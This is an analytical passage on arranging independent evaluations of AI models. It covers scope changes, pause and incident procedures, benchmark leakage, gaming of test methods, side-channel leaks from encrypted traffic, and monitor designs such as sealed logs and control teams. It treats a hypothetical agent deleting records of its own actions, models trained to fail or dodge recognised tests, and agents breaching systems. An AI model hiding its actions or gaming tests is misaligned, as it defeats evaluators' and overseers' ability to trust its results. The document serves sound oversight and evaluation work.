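Someone also has to decide whether the evaluator acted in good faith. When the proposal appeared, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves in their safe harbours for security research. Longpre and colleagues consider changing this the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because a company that decides alone can withdraw its protection whenever it likes.

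### When the evaluator finds something unexpected

Suppose that on day four, the agent starts deleting records of its own actions. The evaluator wants to find out whether the agent also does this outside hacking tasks, but rule 7 doesn't allow other subjects. Sticking to the original plan may mean missing the most important result of the test, but if the evaluator can widen the scope whenever it likes, the rules do little to limit the test.

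NIST lets testers depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed the rules or is in command. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge. These positions are compatible if the agreement separates changes to the method from changes to the bounds. The evaluator could rewrite prompts, repeat runs or drop tasks as long as it stayed within all eight rules. A new subject, a new outside connection or a higher request limit would need a written amendment.

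An amendment has to come quickly to be useful in a ten-day test. The agreement could name one person on each side who can approve amendments, and give the owner a working day to reply. Charnock and colleagues recommend that owners grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should explain to the evaluator. The same principle could apply to changes of scope, though an owner that approves a change in a hurry may expose something sensitive without adequate safeguards.

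Asking for wider bounds can itself reveal an interim finding. In the example, the evaluator could ask to add "general office tasks" and another 10,000 requests without mentioning the deleted records. The owner would learn that the evaluator had found something of interest, but not what the agent had done. The monitor needs the new rules before the extra runs start, or it will flag those runs.

Some discoveries should go to the owner immediately. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses within a set number of hours. This gives up some confidentiality because the owner learns a result before the test ends, but the evaluator can describe the capability without sharing the task that revealed it. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues suggest, a researcher whose test exposes other people's private data stops testing, reports the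 problem and deletes all copies.

### From an alarm to a resumed run

NIST's template includes criteria for halting a test, a list of people to call and a process for resuming. For the cyber evaluation, the procedure might run as follows, with time limits that are only illustrative.

1. If a test machine reaches the internet, software disconnects it within seconds and freezes the run. The evaluator's duty officer can also pause a run manually under any rule. The owner can suspend a key itself if it sees a breach of rule 1 or 2. For other concerns, it calls the duty officer, and can suspend the keys if nobody responds within 15 minutes.
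2. The duty officer decides which other runs to stop. NIST notes that testers often need to suspend work only on the systems directly involved. But if the cause could affect every run, as an open firewall could, all of them should stop.
3. The evaluator examines the record that triggered the alarm, such as the time, the machine and the outside address. If this doesn't explain what happened, it reads the surrounding part of the transcript. The owner receives the triggering record and a written explanation. It sees an excerpt of the transcript only if the explanation leaves a serious question open, or if the agent has affected someone else's system.
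4. The evaluator has four hours to contest the flag. If the two sides still disagree, an independent reviewer whom they chose before the test decides within a day.
5. After a false alarm, work resumes at once. After a real breach, it resumes when the evaluator has fixed the cause and the contacts on both sides have approved the restart in writing. The owner extends the test by the time lost.
6. Both sides receive a short record of the incident the same day. The evaluator's final report lists every pause, with its length, the rule involved, who ordered it and which results it affected.

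The first response has to be automated because harm can spread within an hour, as it did from the package that Mythos 5 published. Suspending the API key would prevent the model from choosing its next step, but a program that the agent had already started could keep running. Only the evaluator can isolate the test machines, so the owner needs to be able to reach the evaluator's duty officer at any hour.

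Freezing a machine preserves its memory and files, which an investigator may need and a shutdown could destroy. It may also let the run continue later, though some connections will probably have timed out. Those timeouts could lower the model's score, so the evaluator should mark interrupted runs and check whether the overall result changes without them.

The evaluator needs good records to contest a flag. NIST recommends logging the date and time, the tester, the source and target machines, the tool and the command. It also notes that recordings of the testers' actions can help rebut accusations that they caused damage. The evaluator can often answer a flag with a few lines of such a log. For example, if a request came from an unlisted address, the log might show that a staff member's connection had switched to a backup line.

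Longpre and colleagues sketch a comparable process for independent researchers. Researchers would register in advance, giving their names, keys, institutions, timetable and any sensitive topics. If the company flagged an account, it would check the institution, whether the activity matched the registered topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. It could still suspend the account, but it would have to give its reasons, and the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues suggest a time limit of, for example, 30 days, which is far too long for a ten-day evaluation.

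### When the owner wants to block a finding

An owner that can stop a test can also use this power to prevent a result it doesn't want, even without cancelling the evaluation. If the model is due for release in two weeks, a few unexplained pauses might keep the evaluator from finishing in time.

The closest example in Longpre and colleagues' paper involves Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account, without warning or justification, while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The case shows how little a tester can do when the company has no obligation to explain itself, but Southen was an independent researcher using a released product, so it doesn't show that owners interrupt evaluations they have agreed to.

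The owner still needs to be able to act before it has proof, because a thief could keep using a stolen key while the owner tried to convince a reviewer. The agreement should therefore let the owner suspend a key on suspicion, but make the suspension hard to prolong. For example, the owner could be required to restore access unless it cited a numbered rule and supplied the record behind its suspicion within two hours. Longpre and colleagues' model commitment also includes a promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests.

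Adding the lost time to the end of the test reduces the benefit of delay, but only if the owner also waits for the result before releasing the model, which few owners are likely to promise. A more realistic safeguard might be to let the evaluator publish whatever it has found by the release date and explain why the test is incomplete.

Keeping interim results confidential also helps, because an owner that doesn't know how the test is going cannot time a pause to stop a bad result. This protection is weaker if the owner can read the model's replies, since its staff might work out the result. It would help if the power to pause belonged to a security officer who has no role in releasing the model and no access to those replies.

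Publicity is probably the strongest deterrent. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let an owner block publication of the findings but would still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. The disclosure could also include any pause the owner ordered and the rule it cited. If an evaluator's contract requires the owner's approval to publish, the agreement would need to exempt these facts. Charnock and colleagues also say evaluators should avoid payments that depend on the outcome. Withholding the fee after an early stop could have a similar effect, so the evaluator should be paid for the work it has done even if the test doesn't finish.

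These terms cannot force an owner to continue. If an evaluation is voluntary, the owner can end it and choose a different evaluator next time. But the agreement can ensure that the evaluator keeps the results it already has and can tell others that the owner stopped the test.

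## What an evaluator gives away by being watched

Monitoring exposes an evaluator's questions more than ordinary API access does, because the model's owner may keep the text for longer, let staff read it, or run software that can block a request. Testers have documented blocked requests, and researchers have measured how much encrypted traffic reveals, but some of the other drawbacks for evaluators are supported mainly by argument.

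### Test items in training data

Test questions can contaminate training data through employees as well as through logged traffic. An employee who reads a question while monitoring the test could write a similar one for training without meaning to copy it.

Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model's true accuracy is 50%. If 40 of the questions leak into its training data and it then answers 95% of those correctly, it gets 38 of the leaked questions and 80 of the other 160 right. Its score is therefore 118 out of 200, or 59%.

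At 50% accuracy, a clean test of this size has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the leak raised the score by about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a score this high less than 1% of the time, so most readers would take it for a real improvement.

The leak is also hard to detect. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 new questions of the same difficulty and the model scores 50% on them. The nine-point gap between the two scores is only about 1.8 standard errors, because both now contain random error, and a gap that size isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

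In a test of dangerous capabilities, accidentally training the model on the questions makes it look more dangerous than it is. An owner that wanted the model to look safe could instead train it to fail the leaked questions. If the model then got only 5% of those questions right, its overall score would fall to 41%.

#### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, assumes some leakage will happen. Its second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private tasks, which the foundation sends to companies' APIs, and 120 fully private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The third benchmark consists of interactive games, 55 of them semi-private, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

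Under its current policy, ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose model it tests. It accepts that tasks may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private ones have leaked.

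That warning sign stops working when models get nearly everything right, because the two scores can then differ only slightly. ARC Prize's *Results* show several models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that all users let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5's scores on the first two benchmarks but not the third, and it is unclear when or on what terms it ran them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic offered its next major model, Claude Opus 5, with no data retention. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results for that model on all three benchmarks.

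#### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI makes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The group's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

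Most of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had believed only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the questions in the set of 50. A company that has the questions can pay someone to solve them.

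Epoch has since kept some questions from OpenAI entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* sets out who had what when it tested that model, and how GPT-5.4 Pro scored on each part:

| Part of the benchmark | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, 237 problems | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, 53 problems | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest), 28 problems | Questions and solutions | 25% |
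| Tier 4, 20 problems | Nothing | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. These figures don't suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a modest benefit could easily go undetected. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points to be significant.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Despite this access, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

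OpenAI obtained the problems by paying for them, not by monitoring a test. But even if an owner never misused the questions it read while monitoring, the evaluator would have the same trouble proving that to anyone who doubted the score.

### Gaming the method without the questions

An owner can also raise a score by learning how the evaluator tests, without seeing any of the questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that measures only a classifier's true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. An owner who knows this is the only measure could make the classifier stricter, so that it might catch 95% but wrongly block 30%. The reported score would rise, although many users would find the classifier worse.

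Knowing a test's format may also help. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies tune their systems to the kind of logic ARC's puzzles require. They can do this with the public tasks alone.

Knowing the markers' preferences can have a similar effect, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) showed in a small simulation. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, with GPT-4o and Claude each judging which answers were better. GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy 49% of the time, while Claude preferred it 61% of the time. None of the test questions had leaked, but the result depended on whether the judge had also supplied the training answers. Both judges were models, so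 human markers may behave differently.

An evaluator that uses a model to mark answers should choose that model carefully. If it runs on the API of the tested model's owner, the owner also receives the marking instructions.

#### The Volkswagen comparison

Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of gaming to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They quote the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found that software in some Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. Outside the test, the software made the emission controls less effective. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have recognised the test so precisely if it had known less about the procedure.

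The comparison fails in an important way because Volkswagen's cars were in other people's hands and had to detect the test by themselves. AI developers usually know when tests are taking place and keep control of the model, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. A developer could therefore give the evaluator's account a more cautious version of the model without knowing any of the questions.

Keeping questions and methods confidential can stop an owner from preparing for a particular test, but not from substituting a different model. To rule that out, the evaluator needs a reliable way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the owner releases. Once the model is released, the evaluator could also repeat part of the test through an ordinary customer account, if the terms of use allow it.

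### Questions that are dangerous in themselves

Some test material could cause harm if it reached the wrong person. A question about a failed laboratory procedure may have to describe most of a working one, and a hacking task may contain a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators have a further reason to protect such items when they relate to national security, but cite no case in which one leaked.

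Government tests can also involve state secrets. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* mentions a June 2026 US executive order that set up classified benchmarking of the most capable models' cyber capabilities. Even without the answers, classified questions could reveal which weaknesses a government knows about or which attacks it fears.

Monitoring may expose the most dangerous test questions more than the others. Software that looks for dangerous content will tend to flag them, and any human reviewer who checks flagged items will read them. The owner may also keep flagged material longer than the rest, which gives an intruder more time to steal it.

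How much this matters depends on the material. A large AI company that runs its own biology tests probably has similar questions already, so another copy may add little risk. That is much less likely for classified material, and an evaluator that handles it may be unable to use an ordinary commercial API.

### Early results and avoided questions

An owner that can read the model's answers can estimate the result before the test ends. Suppose the testing group with 300 virology questions asks 30 a day. After three days, the owner's experts could mark the 90 answers and usually predict the final score to within about ten percentage points. The owner would then have a week to draft a public rebuttal or train the model to refuse the particular requests it had seen. It could also press the evaluator to change its scoring before the evaluator reached a conclusion.

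ARC Prize's policy guards against some of this. The foundation says it doesn't withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request, and it publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release. It also tells companies not to expect repeated feedback that they could use to improve a model. These rules show that ARC Prize takes the risk seriously, but they aren't evidence that a company has applied such pressure.

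An early response from the owner can help when the test is faulty. Epoch's corrections show that even problems vetted by expert mathematicians can contain many errors. But the evaluator can usually get this help after the last run, by showing the owner a few disputed items before publishing.

A watched evaluator might also avoid some questions. If it depends on the model's owner for access to the next model, it may hesitate to test whether the current one would help the owner hide a safety problem. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is hard to fully trust an evaluator's independence without adequate privacy, but they offer no data on tests that evaluators dropped. Such data would be hard to collect because an evaluator that quietly drops a test leaves no record of it. The account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues documented give testers a reason to be careful, but they aren't evidence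 that monitoring changed anyone's plans.

There is better evidence that exposure can make evaluators openly withhold tests. ARC Prize held back material from Fable 5, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts because of the retention policy. They were protecting their questions, and there is no indication that they feared offending Anthropic.

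An evaluator worried about self-censorship could write down its planned tests before it learns how the owner will monitor them. It could then list the tests it dropped in its final report.

### When automated checks block legitimate testers

Fable 5 also shows how an owner's software can affect a test by acting on the prompts it screens. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged prompt sent through the API produced a refusal. The evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

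Anthropic's own applications switched to the weaker model automatically. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers could therefore attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

The effect of refusals on scores depended heavily on the subject. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 94th with 56% when refusals counted as failures. The choice between these scoring methods changed its overall score on the Vals Index by less than a quarter of a point. The evaluators said that Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks.

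These evaluators were testing the public version of the model, so a refusal is a valid result if the aim is to learn what customers can do with Fable 5. But it gives little information about what the underlying model could do without the safeguard, which is usually what a dangerous-capability test is meant to measure. Such tests also focus on the subjects the classifiers block most often. The usual remedy is for the owner to switch off the relevant classifiers for the evaluator's account, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for the UK institute.

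A similar problem arose outside evaluation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team instead examined more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in those records from leaving its systems.

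OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, argues that the model could do the work but the provider could not check who was asking or why. It proposes that a requester send verifiable claims about its identity, the origin of its data and its purpose, so that the provider can grant a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own framework and has not shown that it would have worked in this case.

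Part of the solution is simpler for a contracted evaluator, because the owner already knows who the evaluator is and can exempt its account in advance. Requiring proof of purpose for every request could be a problem, since explaining in detail why a prompt is legitimate might reveal the test. Agreeing on one purpose for the whole evaluation, such as "testing cyber capabilities", would be safer.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

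An observer can learn something about a test without reading any of it. Encryption hides the content of API traffic but not metadata such as the size, timing and direction of each packet. Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. The usual encryption adds a fixed number of bytes, so an observer can estimate a token's length from the size of its packet. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that if a packet holds several tokens, the observer learns only their combined length.

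Even token lengths can reveal the content of an AI assistant's responses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They scored each classifier on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are correct. For 13 of the models, the best classifier scored at least 98%.

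McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test on a single topic.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), classifiers used only the traffic from a model's replies to sort new prompts into six categories, including adversarial requests. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. For teams of agents, the classifiers picked the right task out of ten about 85% of the time, or 67% to 78% of the time when given only one agent's traffic. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list, so accuracy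 on real traffic may be lower.

Today, metadata is mainly useful to outsiders, such as the evaluator's internet provider or someone on its office network, because the model's owner can already read the prompts. It would become useful to the owner if the owner couldn't see the prompts, or if it deleted them but kept its billing and network records. Three hundred very short replies would suggest a multiple-choice test, while 2,000 requests of growing length would suggest an agent working through a long task.

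The checks on accounts and request numbers in the cyber example therefore reveal a little about the test, even though no one reads the requests. They are usually still worth doing, because the owner often knows the general subject from the contract already, and it can't train the model on the questions if it knows only the topic and the number of requests.

After McDonald and Bar Or told OpenAI and Microsoft about the problem, both companies began adding random amounts of padding to streamed replies to make the traffic harder to interpret. In a test on GPT-4o mini, the padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but reduced it much less for GPT-4o mini.

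An evaluator can also ask for each reply in one piece, since it rarely needs to watch the text appear. An observer would then see little more than the reply's total size and the delay before it arrived. Even so, in Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that used only the reply's size identified the prompt's category 37% of the time.

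## Choosing what the monitor sees and who runs it

An evaluator can limit these losses by negotiating what the monitor sees and who operates it. If an employee of the model owner reads every prompt, the owner learns the whole test. A program that only counts requests reveals almost nothing about the test, but it wouldn't detect an agent attacking a stranger's server. Most workable arrangements lie between these two. For each one, the parties need to know which breaches it would catch, how quickly it would catch them, and what the owner would learn.

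### Seven designs compared

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Design | Breaches it would catch | How quickly | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full live view by the owner | Forbidden topics, stolen keys, and harmful actions that show up in an agent's transcript | Minutes, if someone is reading | Every question and answer |
| Live view by a separate owner team, barred from model development | The same | The same, if the team has enough staff | The team learns everything, but the developers learn nothing if the separation holds |
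| Metadata only | Stolen keys and excess requests, plus forbidden connections if the evaluator shares its network records | Seconds to minutes | The number, size and timing of requests |
| Automated screening that reports only flags | Whatever the software can recognise in text or commands | Seconds | The rule, the time and a transcript number |
| Monitoring by the evaluator, with reports to the owner | Most breaches by agents and most honest mistakes, but not misconduct the evaluator wants to hide | Seconds to stop a run, minutes to hours to tell the owner | What the evaluator reports |
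| Trusted intermediary | Any of the above, if both sides send it their records | Minutes | What the agreement lets the intermediary pass on |
| Sealed logs opened only for cause | Nothing by themselves, but they help establish what happened | Hours to days after someone becomes suspicious | Nothing until someone opens them, then only the opened entries |

With an ordinary API, the owner can still read prompts on its servers under all seven designs, so the evaluator has to trust the owner not to use them for other purposes. Preventing the owner from reading them would require a different technical setup, such as running both the model and the screening software in an enclave.

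A "full" view also has gaps. An agent's transcript may show a forbidden connection, but the owner doesn't see the evaluator's network traffic or who opens the transcripts unless the evaluator sends those records too.

The incidents that came to light in July 2026 call for different monitoring designs. Network metadata would probably have been enough for Irregular's tests, which were supposed to run offline. At the UK AI Security Institute, where agents were allowed online, a monitor would also have needed to know the scope of the exercise. Automated screening of a hacking test also requires the scope, so if the owner runs the software, the evaluator has to disclose that part of the test.

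Monitoring by the evaluator avoids this, and it does well on all three questions if the evaluator is honest and competent. But the evaluator has little reason to report misconduct by its own staff, and the owner can't tell an uneventful test from one where the evaluator has concealed a breach.

### A small informed team inside the tested company

A separate owner team lets the company see the whole test while keeping it from the people who train the model. European banks use a similar arrangement in security tests under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes and national authorities adopt. Hired testers attack a bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's security staff defend those systems without knowing that the attack is a test. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a small "control team" inside the bank manages the test. Within the bank,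 only that team and the management body know about it.

The control team approves the testers' plan and meets them at least once a week. The ECB also recommends daily contact. The team can halt the test temporarily or completely at any time if it is worried about damage to a system. The testers log all their actions, and everyone refers to the bank by a code name.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says the control team should be as small as possible and must work separately from both the testers and the defenders. Its members should sign confidentiality agreements. If the defenders mistake the test for a real attack and start shutting down critical servers, or someone files a police report, the team's leader should pause the test and deal with the problem while disclosing as little as possible.

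Much of this is now law for the financial firms that authorities select for testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) limits knowledge of a test to those who need it and requires testers to report at least weekly. It also lets the control team's leader suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of damage or disruption.

A model owner could set up an equivalent team of three or four employees who have no part in training the model or deciding on its release. The team would watch the test live and could halt it, but would tell colleagues only whether the test was running, paused or finished. The contract could let the evaluator approve the team's members and see a record of every transcript they opened.

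There are three important differences between the two settings:

- **How long the secret has to last.** After a bank test, the defenders learn about it and replay the attack with the testers. An evaluator may want to use the same questions for years. If a member of the owner's team moves to a training team six months later, they may still remember some of the questions. The agreement would therefore need to restrict such moves for as long as the questions stay in use.
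- **Outside supervision.** A test manager from the public authority approves the bank's control team and any change to it. If someone compromises the secrecy of the test, the manager can refuse to certify it. An AI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has no such authority to turn to.
- **What the company has at stake.** TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark, but an evaluation can affect whether a model is released on time. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early to meet a deadline. A separate monitoring team could face the same pressure, because it works for the same executives.

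A separate team is therefore better protection against accidental leaks than against a company determined to learn the test. It also takes a lot of staff time. The ECB's guidance estimates that the team's leader spends 10 to 30 hours a week on a test during the attack phase, and each other member spends 8 to 16 hours. Watching agents that run day and night would take considerably more.

### How much of the test false alarms expose

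Reading only flagged transcripts would take far less time and expose much less of the test. How much less depends mainly on the number of false alarms.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 test items and produces one transcript for each. Four of the transcripts contain a breach. The screening software detects 90% of breaches, and it wrongly flags 2% of the transcripts without one. On average, the number of flags is:

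- correct flags: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6
- false alarms: 0.02 × 1,996 = 39.9
- total: about 44

About 40 of the 44 flags are therefore false, although the software classifies 98% of the harmless transcripts correctly. Harmless transcripts outnumber breaches by about 500 to one, so even a 2% error rate produces many more false alarms than real detections. The software could also miss a breach. If it detects each one independently, its chance of catching all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

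If an employee of the owner reads every flagged transcript, each run exposes about 2% of the test set. Suppose the evaluator reuses the items for ten runs, perhaps on successive models, and the false alarms fall on random items each time. The chance that an item is never falsely flagged is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the false alarms alone expose about 18% of the test set. Including real breaches would raise this to about 20%, if they also fell at random.

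False alarms probably won't be random, because some items look more suspicious than others. A question about a dangerous pathogen may trigger the software every time. If the same 40 items cause the false alarms in every run, the owner learns all of them in the first run, and the exposed share stays at 2%. But those items may be the most sensitive in the test.

False alarms are easier to manage when they are predictable. If the owner shares the screening software, the evaluator can run it on the test set beforehand and reword or replace the items it flags. The evaluator could also keep those items and compare the model's score on them with its score on the rest, though 40 questions are too few to reveal a small leak. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for 40 questions is about eight percentage points, so a gap would need to be about 16 points to be statistically significant.

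The evaluator's staff could also read the flags first. The table shows what happens if they dismiss nine out of ten false alarms and pass on every real breach.

| Who reads the flags | Transcripts the owner reads per run | Share of the test set exposed by false alarms after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reads all of them, and false alarms fall at random | 44 | 18% |
| The owner reads all of them, and false alarms hit the same items | 44 | 2% |
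| The evaluator dismisses most false alarms first, and the rest fall at random | 8 | 2% |

Letting the evaluator dismiss flags means trusting it not to dismiss a real breach. A third party could check a sample of the dismissed flags, but a breach might not be in the sample.

These figures all assume one transcript per item, but evaluators often give an agent several attempts at the same task. With 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, there would still be 2,000 transcripts and about 40 false alarms. But each task would have ten chances of causing one, so the owner could see about 18% of the tasks after the test is run once. In the cyber evaluation, all 60 runs take place on the same simulated network, so one flagged transcript could reveal most of the test. For such a test, someone other than the owner should read the flags.

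### How sealed logs work

If the owner can't read the transcripts, it may worry that the evaluator will change them before an investigation. A sealed log makes such changes detectable. The evaluator keeps the log and gives the owner a cryptographic commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal the log's contents but will no longer match the log if anyone changes it.

Commitments use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its code or find a second text with the same code.

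The log works as follows:

1. Each time something happens, such as a request to the model or a connection from a test machine, the evaluator's software writes an entry, rᵢ.
2. The software adds a secret random number, sᵢ, and computes the commitment cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ rᵢ). H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Without the random number, the owner could guess a short entry, hash its guess and see whether the codes matched.
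3. The software links the commitment to everything before it by computing hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ).
4. At a fixed interval, perhaps once a minute, the software sends the latest hᵢ to the owner as a checkpoint. The owner learns that the log is still running, but nothing about its contents.

Suppose a company complains on day four that a test machine attacked its website at 14:10. The owner asks for the entries from 14:00 to 14:20. The evaluator hands over those entries and their random numbers, but only the commitments for the rest of the log. The owner recomputes the chain and compares the result with the checkpoints it received that day. If the evaluator has altered, removed or reordered an entry, the result won't match the checkpoints.

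Several recent designs for recording the actions of AI agents use similar chains. *Mandato* (2026) links its records this way and seals them in batches using a Merkle tree. The software builds the tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one code is left. Someone can then prove that a single entry belongs to a batch without handing over the commitments to all the others. For a batch of 120,000 entries, the proof needs only about 17 hashes.

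Someone other than the evaluator has to hold the checkpoints. Otherwise, the evaluator could change an entry, recompute every later code and present a chain that looked intact. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that anyone holding a later record can detect a deletion. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that keeps the whole log itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amazon's log service for cloud customers, because its integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon and fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Either side of an evaluation could be a party to a dispute, so it is safest to send the checkpoints to both the owner and an independent timestamping service.

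#### What a sealed log can't prove

Checkpoints show that nobody has changed the log, but they can't show that the log is complete. If the evaluator's software leaves out an entry, the chain is still valid. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, completeness has to be tested against a record that somebody else writes.

Some activity in an evaluation is also recorded outside the log, and comparing the two records can reveal gaps. If the owner's billing system counted 120,000 requests but the log contains only 118,400, then 1,600 are missing from the log. The evaluator's cloud provider may have its own records of network connections. But if a staff member photographs a screen, there may be no second record.

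Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed, who writes them, and how to judge the claim from them. For the rule against internet connections, the claim might be: "No test machine connected to an outside address between day one and day ten, according to the cloud provider's network log." One confirmed connection would contradict the claim, and a complete log showing none would support it. If an hour of the log were missing and the rest showed no breach, the claim would be undecidable under Zhao's scheme, so the evaluator couldn't present the gap as evidence of good conduct.

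A sealed log can't stop a breach either. The only warning it gives during the test is a missing checkpoint, which shows that logging has failed or someone has switched it off. The log therefore has to be used alongside another form of monitoring.

The two sides also need to agree on what justifies opening the log. An owner that could demand entries whenever it liked could obtain the test piece by piece. The agreement could limit the grounds to a complaint from an outside party, an unexplained difference between two records, or a flag the evaluator hasn't answered within the agreed time. An independent reviewer could then open only the relevant entries and decide whether the owner needs to see them. The evaluator would know which test items had been exposed and could retire them.

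### Trusted intermediaries

The independent reviewer is a limited form of trusted intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a broader form, in which a neutral party can see the entire evaluation, checks relevant information and discloses it to each side. This requires no new technology, but they expect it to be politically difficult because owners would have to give up some control.

In the cyber evaluation, the evaluator would send the intermediary its transcripts, network records and scope, and the owner would send its account records. The intermediary could then check nearly all the rules, including the ban on other subjects. On days without a breach, the owner would receive only a one-line notice saying so. After a breach, the owner would learn which rule was broken, when, and what the intermediary had stopped. To stop anything, the intermediary would need the power to suspend the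 API keys and a direct line to the evaluator's duty officer.

The drawbacks of using an intermediary are mostly practical. It would hold another copy of the test set and of any dangerous answers, which a thief could target. It would need staff who understood both AI agents and the subject of the test. Many organisations with such staff are themselves evaluators or model owners, and might compete with one of the parties. Payment could also bias the intermediary, so the two sides might agree in advance to split a fixed fee.

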